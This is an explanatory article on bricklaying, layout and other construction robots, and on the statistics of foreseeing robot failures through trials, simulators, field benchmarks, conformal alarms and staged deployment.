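The bricklaying robot SAM, or Semi-Automated Mason, laid an average of 3,000 bricks a day on a federal building in Virginia, Construction Dive reports. It laid 250,000 bricks, 70% of the project's total. On another project, SAM worked with two masons and a labourer and laid up to 2,700 bricks a day, according to Pepper Construction. The work would otherwise have taken six to eight masons, each laying 350 to 400 bricks a day. SAM therefore replaced about half the crew or slightly more, although it laid bricks around seven times as fast as one mason. In ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick*, the chief executive of SAM's maker says the robot can build only some kinds of structure and suits long, straight walls.

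The Australian company FBR uses larger parts. Its Hadrian X machine built the walls of a house in Florida from 1,912 concrete blocks, each about 40 centimetres long, in a single shift with three operators. FBR dates the job to November 2024.

Monumental, a Dutch company, instead uses teams of three small robots, in which one lays bricks and mortar and the other two bring supplies. The company has a fleet of more than 150 robots and has built over 100 homes in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (2026). Scottish Construction Now's *Robot bricklayers set for UK trial amid labour shortages* reports that each bricklaying robot lays about 500 bricks in an eight-hour shift. That is close to a mason's pace, though the figure is per robot, not per person on site. Fortune (2024) reported that masons still smoothed the mortar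 joints and installed the ties that hold the brickwork to the rest of the house.

Walking robots are at an earlier stage. In *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (2026), Sorensen, vom Hofe and Fitzek had a robot dog with an arm build ten curved walls, each from 14 wooden blocks. It completed all ten without help. The average error was below 10 millimetres, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 28 millimetres. The researchers used no mortar and put a non-slip mat under the first layer. In a separate outdoor test, the robot climbed stairs between the supply of blocks and the wall, which a wheeled robot could not have done. The researchers did not measure its accuracy in that test.

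### How builders make a site predictable

Earlier approaches tried to prepare an agent for variety with simulation, recordings or practice. Builders can also remove some of the variety before the robot arrives. They do this in several ways:

- Surveyed reference points show a robot where it is. Layout robots use control points, Monumental puts fixed sensor units around the site, and the robot dog looked for printed markers.
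- A digital building model shows where things belong. The researchers exported the position of every wooden block from design software.
- Standard parts reduce the number of different movements. FBR's machine handles uniform blocks, and TyBot works best on straight patterns of steel.
- Prepared work areas keep obstacles away or guide the machine. ForConstructionPros notes that TyBot needs horizontal steel with rails already in place. Builders install these rails to guide the machine that levels the concrete.

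Because of this preparation, little of the behaviour has to be learned. The robot dog followed walking routes that a person had recorded, and a script moved its arm through the same sequence for each block. Learning is more useful for perception. Monumental trained computer vision models to recognise and measure bricks, which vary slightly in shape. Its mortar nozzle adjusts its vibration and flow as it works, because mortar can behave like a solid or a liquid.

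Preparation does not remove every distribution shift. A couple of weeks before one of its early jobs, Monumental learned that the bricks would be completely black. Its vision model had trained on red and lighter bricks and could not recognise black ones. Wessling (2026), in *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*, reports that the team collected new data and retrained the model. New images were enough because the position of the bricks and the shape of the wall posed no new problem.

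Builders can also move the work to a factory, where the floor is flat, the lighting is constant and each part arrives in the same position. Toggle, a New York company, uses industrial robots to assemble cages of reinforcing steel (Fortune, 2019). Reframe Systems, founded by former Amazon Robotics executives, has raised $40 million to build a second automated factory for house components (Quirke, 2026, *Former Amazon Robotics executives take on house-building*). Sorensen and colleagues observe that most successful construction automation has been off-site. But someone still has to prepare the ground, transport the components and seal the joints between them.

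### Do the easiest tasks get the robots?

The table gives rough judgements of how well each task suits an agent that has to learn. It includes waterproofing for comparison.

| Task | Variation | Speed of feedback | Measurability | Reversibility | Ease of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing layouts | Low | Seconds | High: measure the line | High: clean the floor and reprint | High |
| Drilling ceilings | Moderate: pipes, beams, ceiling types | Seconds | High for position, lower for how well an anchor will hold | Low: a filled hole is still a weak spot, and a pierced pipe leaks | Moderate: the drill's vibration is hard to model |
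| Tying steel | Low on straight mats | Seconds | High: the tie is visible | High: cut the wire and retie | Moderate |
| Finishing drywall | Moderate | Hours, once the compound dries | High: light from the side shows bumps | High: sand it or add a coat | Low: wet compound |
| Laying bricks | Moderate to high: bricks, mortar, weather | Seconds for position, years for durability | High for position, low for durability | High until the mortar sets | Low: mortar |
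| Waterproofing | Moderate | Years for some faults | Low once covered | Low once covered | Low: ageing and movement |

Actual use partly matches this ranking. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), a survey of construction companies, found that 45% used robots for layout and 35% for scanning finished work. No other use exceeded 6%. Scanning doesn't alter the building, and layout robots only mark it with ink, so mistakes in either task are easy to correct if someone notices them in time.

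The survey is better evidence of which uses are common than of how fast use is growing. BuiltWorlds (2026) also reported that 79% of contractors used robots to some degree, up from 29% in 2025. But Building Design+Construction's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably* (2025) put the 2025 figure from the same annual survey at 46%. The 79% also includes the 32% of contractors who had gone no further than a trial.

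Several tasks do not fit the ranking. At most 6% of companies reported using robots to tie steel, although it looks almost as suitable as layout. Monumental has built homes with robots, even though bricklaying looks much harder. A bad hole in a ceiling is hard to undo, but the Jaibot can work because surveyors, designers and sensors reduce the chance of drilling in the wrong place. Excavation conditions also vary widely, but Monumental's founder, Salar al Khafaji, told Wessling that robots have gained the most momentum there. He pointed out that heavy earth-moving machines do not have to be precise.

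Painting is another exception. *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch* (Ng, 2026) reports that painting robots are among the most common construction robots in Singapore, yet painting is not a leading use in the BuiltWorlds survey. Paint behaves the same way in both places, but Singapore depends heavily on foreign workers, and some of its public agencies require contractors to use robots. A task's suitability for learning therefore only partly explains whether robots do it.

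### A wrong line and a leaking floor

Comparing layout with waterproofing shows why it matters whether a robot's work can be measured and reversed. A robot that waterproofs a bathroom floor could move much as a layout robot does, driving across flat concrete and applying a liquid where the plan requires it. The site would vary about as much, but mistakes would be harder to detect and undo.

If a layout robot prints the line for a bathroom wall five centimetres out of place, the operator can find the error by measuring the distance to a control point, then clean off the ink and reprint the line. This takes about ten minutes. The operator also knows which line was wrong and can check whether the cause was the model, the calibration or a slipping wheel.

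The error is easy to fix only for a short time. If nobody checks the line, carpenters may build the wall on it that afternoon, and plumbers may run pipes through the wall the next day. Fixing it would then mean taking out their work.

Suppose a waterproofing robot leaves a gap beside the shower drain, and tilers cover the floor the same week, hiding the gap. Four years later, a stain appears on the ceiling below. The owner has to pay someone to remove tiles to find the gap, and by then it may be impossible to tell whether the robot left it, a tiler scraped the coating or the building moved. The company may also have replaced the robot's software many times since it did the work.

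A simple formula shows how such faults accumulate. If a company finishes $\lambda$ rooms a year, a share $p$ of them are faulty, and people discover each fault after $D$ years on average, the number of undiscovered faulty rooms eventually settles at

$$H=\lambda\,p\,D.$$

With 2,000 rooms a year, a fault in 0.5% of them and a delay of four years, $H$ is 40. If each repair costs \$10,000, the company already has \$400,000 of damage that nobody has noticed. A layout robot with the same error rate would make ten mistakes a year, but correcting them would take less than two hours in total if the operator caught each one immediately.

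A repeated software fault would be worse. If an update made the robot leave a gap beside every drain, and the first leak appeared after two years, the company would by then have waterproofed 4,000 rooms with the same fault. Different human crews are less likely to make the same mistake in every room.

Builders can find some faults sooner by plugging the drain, covering the floor with water for a day and looking for leaks before anyone lays tiles. This test would reveal a gap in the coating while it was still easy to fix, but not whether the coating will crack when the building settles. Whether builders can measure the quality of the work therefore depends partly on how people organise it, just as a robot's surroundings do.

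Hidden defects in buildings can be expensive. Construction Enquirer's *Mulalley wins £1.8m claim over defective tower render system* (2026) reports that an English court ordered a German manufacturer to pay for repairs to a block of flats that was unsafe because of faulty render, the coating on its outside walls. One case does not show how common such defects are.

### Cost, coordination and liability

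Cost would remain an obstacle even if robots worked perfectly. In Singapore, a painting robot costs between 80,000 and 180,000 Singapore dollars. One painting company told Ng that a worker supervising three robots can do what used to take six people. Assuming each worker costs 35,000 dollars a year, three robots would save 175,000 dollars a year and pay for themselves in about 1.4 to 3.1 years, excluding maintenance. If the company had only enough suitable work to use them a third of the time, this would take about four to nine years.

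Small jobs cause the same problem, because a contractor has to transport and set up the machine whatever the deck's size. The Wisconsin job covered less than 8,000 square feet, but TyBot's maker told Equipment World that savings become straightforward on decks of about 20,000 square feet (1,900 square metres). At the time, only ten TyBots were working in the United States, despite their high success rate. The maker had begun to offer weekly and monthly leases, which could make smaller jobs worthwhile.

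A robot can also be ready to work before the plans and materials are. Clark found that the Jaibot worked so quickly that the trades had to agree on anchor positions earlier than usual. Al Khafaji points out that even an excellent bricklaying robot cannot work until bricks are delivered. Early agreement also has benefits. In a testimonial in Dusty Robotics' *Automated Layout vs. Manual Layout (Tape, String, and Chalk Line)*, a site manager says that planning the layout with all the trades helped finish a project almost three months early. The planning might have saved some of that time even without a robot.

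Robots may also change which delays a project faces. *Evaluating Vulnerability to Uncertainty in Human-Robot Collaboration* used site observations and interviews to model drywall finishing with the Canvas robot. According to the paper, a robot could reduce uncertainty about labour but make a project more vulnerable in other ways. For example, if one machine does the work of several people, a breakdown can stop all of that work.

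Responsibility for mistakes is harder to assign when a robot does part of the work. A leak could come from the building model, the robot, the material or the person who prepared the surface. Monumental avoids part of this problem by selling finished walls instead of robots. When its robots could not build corners, it paid masons to build them at its own expense. It also inspects each finished section of wall. The contractor buys the wall from a single company, as with any other subcontractor, and that company both pays for the robot's failures and can improve the robot.

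Neither distribution shift nor cost alone can explain slow adoption. TyBot was rare even though it tied nearly every crossing correctly. People still do the irregular parts of most of these jobs, such as unusual steel patterns, complicated drywall shapes and the lintels above windows. In Singapore, where public agencies promote robots and grants offset some of the cost, only about 5% of larger projects have used them, though some of the requirements date only from late 2025. A contractors' representative there told Ng that companies hesitate to buy partly because some robots are unproven.

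The two explanations are connected, because irregular work limits how much money a robot can save. Suppose a mason would need 100 hours to build a wall, and a robot that works six times as fast can lay 70% of the bricks. The robot would take about 12 hours and the mason would take 30 to lay the rest, for a total of 42 hours. Doubling the robot's speed would only reduce the total to 36 hours. If the robot instead learned to handle enough corners and openings to lay 90% of the bricks at its original speed, the total would fall to 25 hours.

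## How can failures be foreseen before an agent is deployed?

The maker of an unproven robot can try to persuade hesitant contractors with videos, trial results, scores from simulation or a record of supervised work. These differ greatly in how useful they are for predicting failures.

### What a video can hide

A video of a robot folding a shirt may show the only success in 100 attempts, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. The makers may also have arranged the scene to avoid anything the robot does badly, or edited the video to make the robot look faster and more reliable. Newman was suspicious of one impressive demonstration because it had so many camera cuts.

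A robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Even an unedited video of a success is therefore weak evidence of how often the robot succeeds. Newman suggests asking which difficulties might have been left out of the scene. Developers have less room to choose their best attempt at public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games. The few videos Newman had watched from the games showed impressive feats and many spectacular failures.

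### What can trials establish?

If a robot succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Figure's Helix 2.5 finished 237 of 420 chores in unfamiliar homes, or 56%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 61%. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

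But attempts in the same home are not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns of a similar problem when each job starts in the state that earlier jobs left behind. Counting such jobs as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. If Figure spread its attempts evenly, each of the 30 homes had 14. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in the same home, for illustration, the margin grows by a factor of

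$$\sqrt{1+(14-1)\times 0.1}\approx 1.5,$$

to about 7 points. If every attempt in a home had the same result, the 420 attempts would be worth only 30, and the margin would be 18 points. None of these intervals covers homes of a kind that Figure did not test.

Most robot experiments use far fewer attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviews 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which report tests on a real robot. Nineteen of those do not give the number of attempts. Among papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10. Eight successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 percentage points takes about 100 attempts, which the simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) also recommends for conclusions about a single task.

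The Toyota Research Institute's robotics team has warned that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots. The testers did not know which policy they were watching, and they matched each object's starting position to a reference image. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases.

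This design is good for comparing policies but not for predicting how well one will perform once deployed. The team made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, because two policies that always succeed are impossible to tell apart. Grading partial progress also reduces the number of attempts a comparison requires. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where researchers needed 80 pass-or-fail attempts to establish a difference but only 18 graded ones. A buyer would still need to know how often the robot finishes the job.

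A perfect record also leaves room for failure. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, which for large $n$ is

$$q\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 1%. The robot dog that built ten walls without help could still fail on about a quarter of its attempts, by the exact calculation. In the earlier example of a \$20,000 mistake, asking a supervisor was worthwhile if the risk exceeded 1 in 10,000. Showing that the risk is below that level would take 30,000 attempts without a failure, or 500 hours at one minute each, and longer if even one attempt failed.

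### Can a simulator predict real performance?

Simulated attempts cost little, so engineers would like to use them in place of real ones. To find out whether a simulator is a good predictor, they run several policies both in simulation and on real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the usual measure, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

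Here $x_i$ is policy $i$'s simulated score, $y_i$ is its real score, and a bar marks an average. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in exact proportion to increases in simulated ones. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in simulation but 40%, 30% and 20% in reality. The correlation is 1 and the simulator correctly identifies the best policy, but its success rates are twice the real ones, so it is a poor guide to whether that policy is ready for use.

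Engineers also check whether the simulator ranks policies in the right order. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced the simulator SIMPLER, penalizes a ranking mistake more when the two policies' real-world performance differs more. Reversing the order of policies that succeed 60% and 58% of the time matters little, but reversing the order of policies that succeed 80% and 60% of the time could lead a company to use a much worse one.

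That paper reported strong agreement between SIMPLER and real robots. A later comparison, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), was less favourable. It tested five vision-language-action models on nine tasks, varying the lighting, layout, instruction wording or objects. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Simulator | Correlation of scores | Correlation of rankings |
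|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| REALM, after brief extra training of each policy in it | 0.88 | 0.88 |

REALM was also the only simulator to reproduce which changes hurt the policies most. Unfamiliar objects did the most harm, and altered lighting or image quality did the least. But the figures are rough, because each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change, which leaves margins of up to 15 points on the real scores. In any single comparison of five policies, a random ranking would also reach a correlation of 0.7 about 12% of the time.

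*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) gives another mixed result for SIMPLER, which ranked about eight in ten pairs of policies correctly. *AutoEval* (2025) found that the simulator's accuracy depends on the policy. On the same task, one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones, so a company that relied on the simulator would have rejected a policy that worked. *AutoEval* instead automates the real tests. The robot resets the scene and a program scores the result, which reduces the human time needed by more than 99%, though both steps occasionally go wrong.

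Models that generate video can also act as simulators. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted one to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real attempts. The simulator did well at ranking eight versions of a policy but underestimated how often they succeeded. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would harm performance more than a new background or extra clutter.

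The team used the same simulator to look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot shut it on a pair of scissors. A real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props. But the generated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Finding no danger in such a search is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe.

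A few real attempts can correct a biased simulator's estimate of how often a policy succeeds. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated scenes. Engineers recreate 50 of those scenes in reality and find that its success rate is 12 points lower than in the matching simulations, so they lower their overall estimate to 58%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this idea to calculate valid confidence intervals. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this method reduces the number of real attempts needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but doesn't reduce it when they are unrelated.

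### Independent tests in many places

A company that tests its own robot chooses the rooms, the tasks and the definition of success. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread these choices across seven universities. Evaluators set up any task they liked, ran two policies in turn without knowing which was which, and recorded the better one. The 612 comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than a conventional test with fixed tasks. The researchers judged accuracy by running every policy on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. *RoboWorld* (2026) later used a learned simulator to rank eight policies and came close to RoboArena's ranking of them. The match improved with more trials.

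A much larger test ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The test compared five vision-language-action models with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None of the eight models succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any of six categories, such as stacking objects or opening and closing things. Overall, success fell from 31% on the tasks people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

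GPT-6 Astra had done far better in the simulated memory tasks and in Toropov's tests. Those tests used different tasks and connecting software, so they do not contradict the new result. But a buyer who had seen only the earlier scores would have expected far too much from the model.

Preparing models for a particular place made a large difference. In a separate part of the study, each vision-language-action model was trained on 20 tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each task recorded on the same robot at the test site. π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts with one type of arm and 94% with a two-armed robot, but no model completed any of the five tasks for a humanoid. The tasks differed from those in the other part of the study, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of the demonstrations.

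Rankings did not carry over well either. With one arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five vision-language-action models without the demonstrations and first with them. Nguyen and colleagues also split the test sites into two random halves and ranked the models on each. About 85% of pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings for two of the robots, but only 59% were for a cheaper arm. Random rankings would match on 50%.

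The study is also not fully independent, because some of its authors helped build MolmoAct2, which ranked highest among the vision-language-action models in all six categories. The evaluators did not know which models they were running, which limits the scope for bias. The low success rates are a more robust finding than the ranking, since they apply to every model, including MolmoAct2.

### Can a robot recognize an unfamiliar situation?

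No test covers every situation, so engineers also try to detect trouble while the robot works. One method trains several networks on the same data and raises an alarm when they disagree. This can work because such networks differ more on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour and colleagues found. *VLA-Scope* (2026) lists other warning signs, such as unusual camera images, inconsistent commands and patterns of activity inside the policy that tend to precede failure.

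These methods produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using past results. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest warning score in each, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They set the threshold at the 95th. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order. Only five of these are above the threshold, so

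$$\Pr(\text{false alarm on a new successful run})\le 5\%.$$

This calculation gives the same guarantee even if the warning score is useless, because the guarantee limits only false alarms and doesn't cover how many failures the robot will detect. Even at this rate, a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day could raise ten false alarms daily, and the people who answer them might stop paying attention.

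Engineers can use the same method to decide when a robot should ask a person for instructions. The robot gives each possible action a probability of being right. The engineers look at 99 past situations in which people identified the right action, and set a threshold at the fifth-lowest probability the robot gave to the right action. In a new situation, the robot lists every action whose probability is at least the threshold. If the list contains exactly one action, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks. The list will include the right action at least 95% of the time. With a threshold of 20%, a robot that gives a 55% probability to putting a mug in the dishwasher and 40% to washing it by hand would ask.

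Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the recorded ones without looking out of place. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantees are least reliable in the unfamiliar places where a robot most needs a warning. In a badly lit home, warning scores may be higher even when the robot is doing well, and perhaps 40% of successful runs will set off the alarm. More dangerously, the robot may assign high confidence to the wrong actions, so the score stays low while it fails.

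*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores from successful runs looked similar on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that a threshold set on familiar tasks can sometimes work on new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses deliberately altered scenes and instructions to train its detector and set its threshold. This can prepare the detector for changes that engineers anticipate, but it probably prepares it less well for others.

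A familiar situation can also be dangerous. If the ground above an unmapped gas pipe looked ordinary, the networks' outputs would agree and no alarm would sound.

### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

Companies can limit the harm from failures they did not foresee by giving an agent more freedom only as evidence accumulates. An excavator's agent might first suggest movements while a person digs, then dig with an operator in the cab, and later work alone in a closed area far from any pipes. Bedrock Robotics similarly tested its machines under supervision before removing the operators from the cabs. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting at low speed, because slow movements make a robot less sensitive to delays, sensor noise and errors in the simulator it trained in.

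A supervised trial works well for finding common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a machine drops one bucketful in 20, the operator will see the problem on the first morning, while it can still be corrected. But suppose an excavator would cause a serious accident once in 10,000 hours on average. A supervised trial of 1,000 hours has a 90% chance of passing without one. If the company then runs 200 machines for 2,000 hours a year each, it should expect about 40 such accidents a year.

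Supervision also affects the test record, because if an operator stops the bucket just above a cable, nobody learns whether the machine would have stopped by itself. Counting every intervention as a failure overstates how often the machine fails, since cautious operators step in when they don't need to, but ignoring interventions discards the most useful evidence.

Each new stage brings its own distribution shift. A thousand hours of slow digging in an empty field provide little evidence about fast digging beside a crew. New software also weakens the old evidence, even if it scores just as well in training. If faults take years to appear, as with a leaking bathroom floor, the company may have moved through every stage before it learns of the first fault.

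Companies can count near misses instead of waiting for a failure that could kill somebody. If an excavator comes within ten centimetres of a known pipe 100 times for every pipe it hits, a few weeks of near misses may reveal a danger that would take years to show up in strikes. The company would have to check that near misses predict strikes, and the ratio between them might change with the soil or the software. The count also leaves out near misses with pipes that are missing from the excavator's map.
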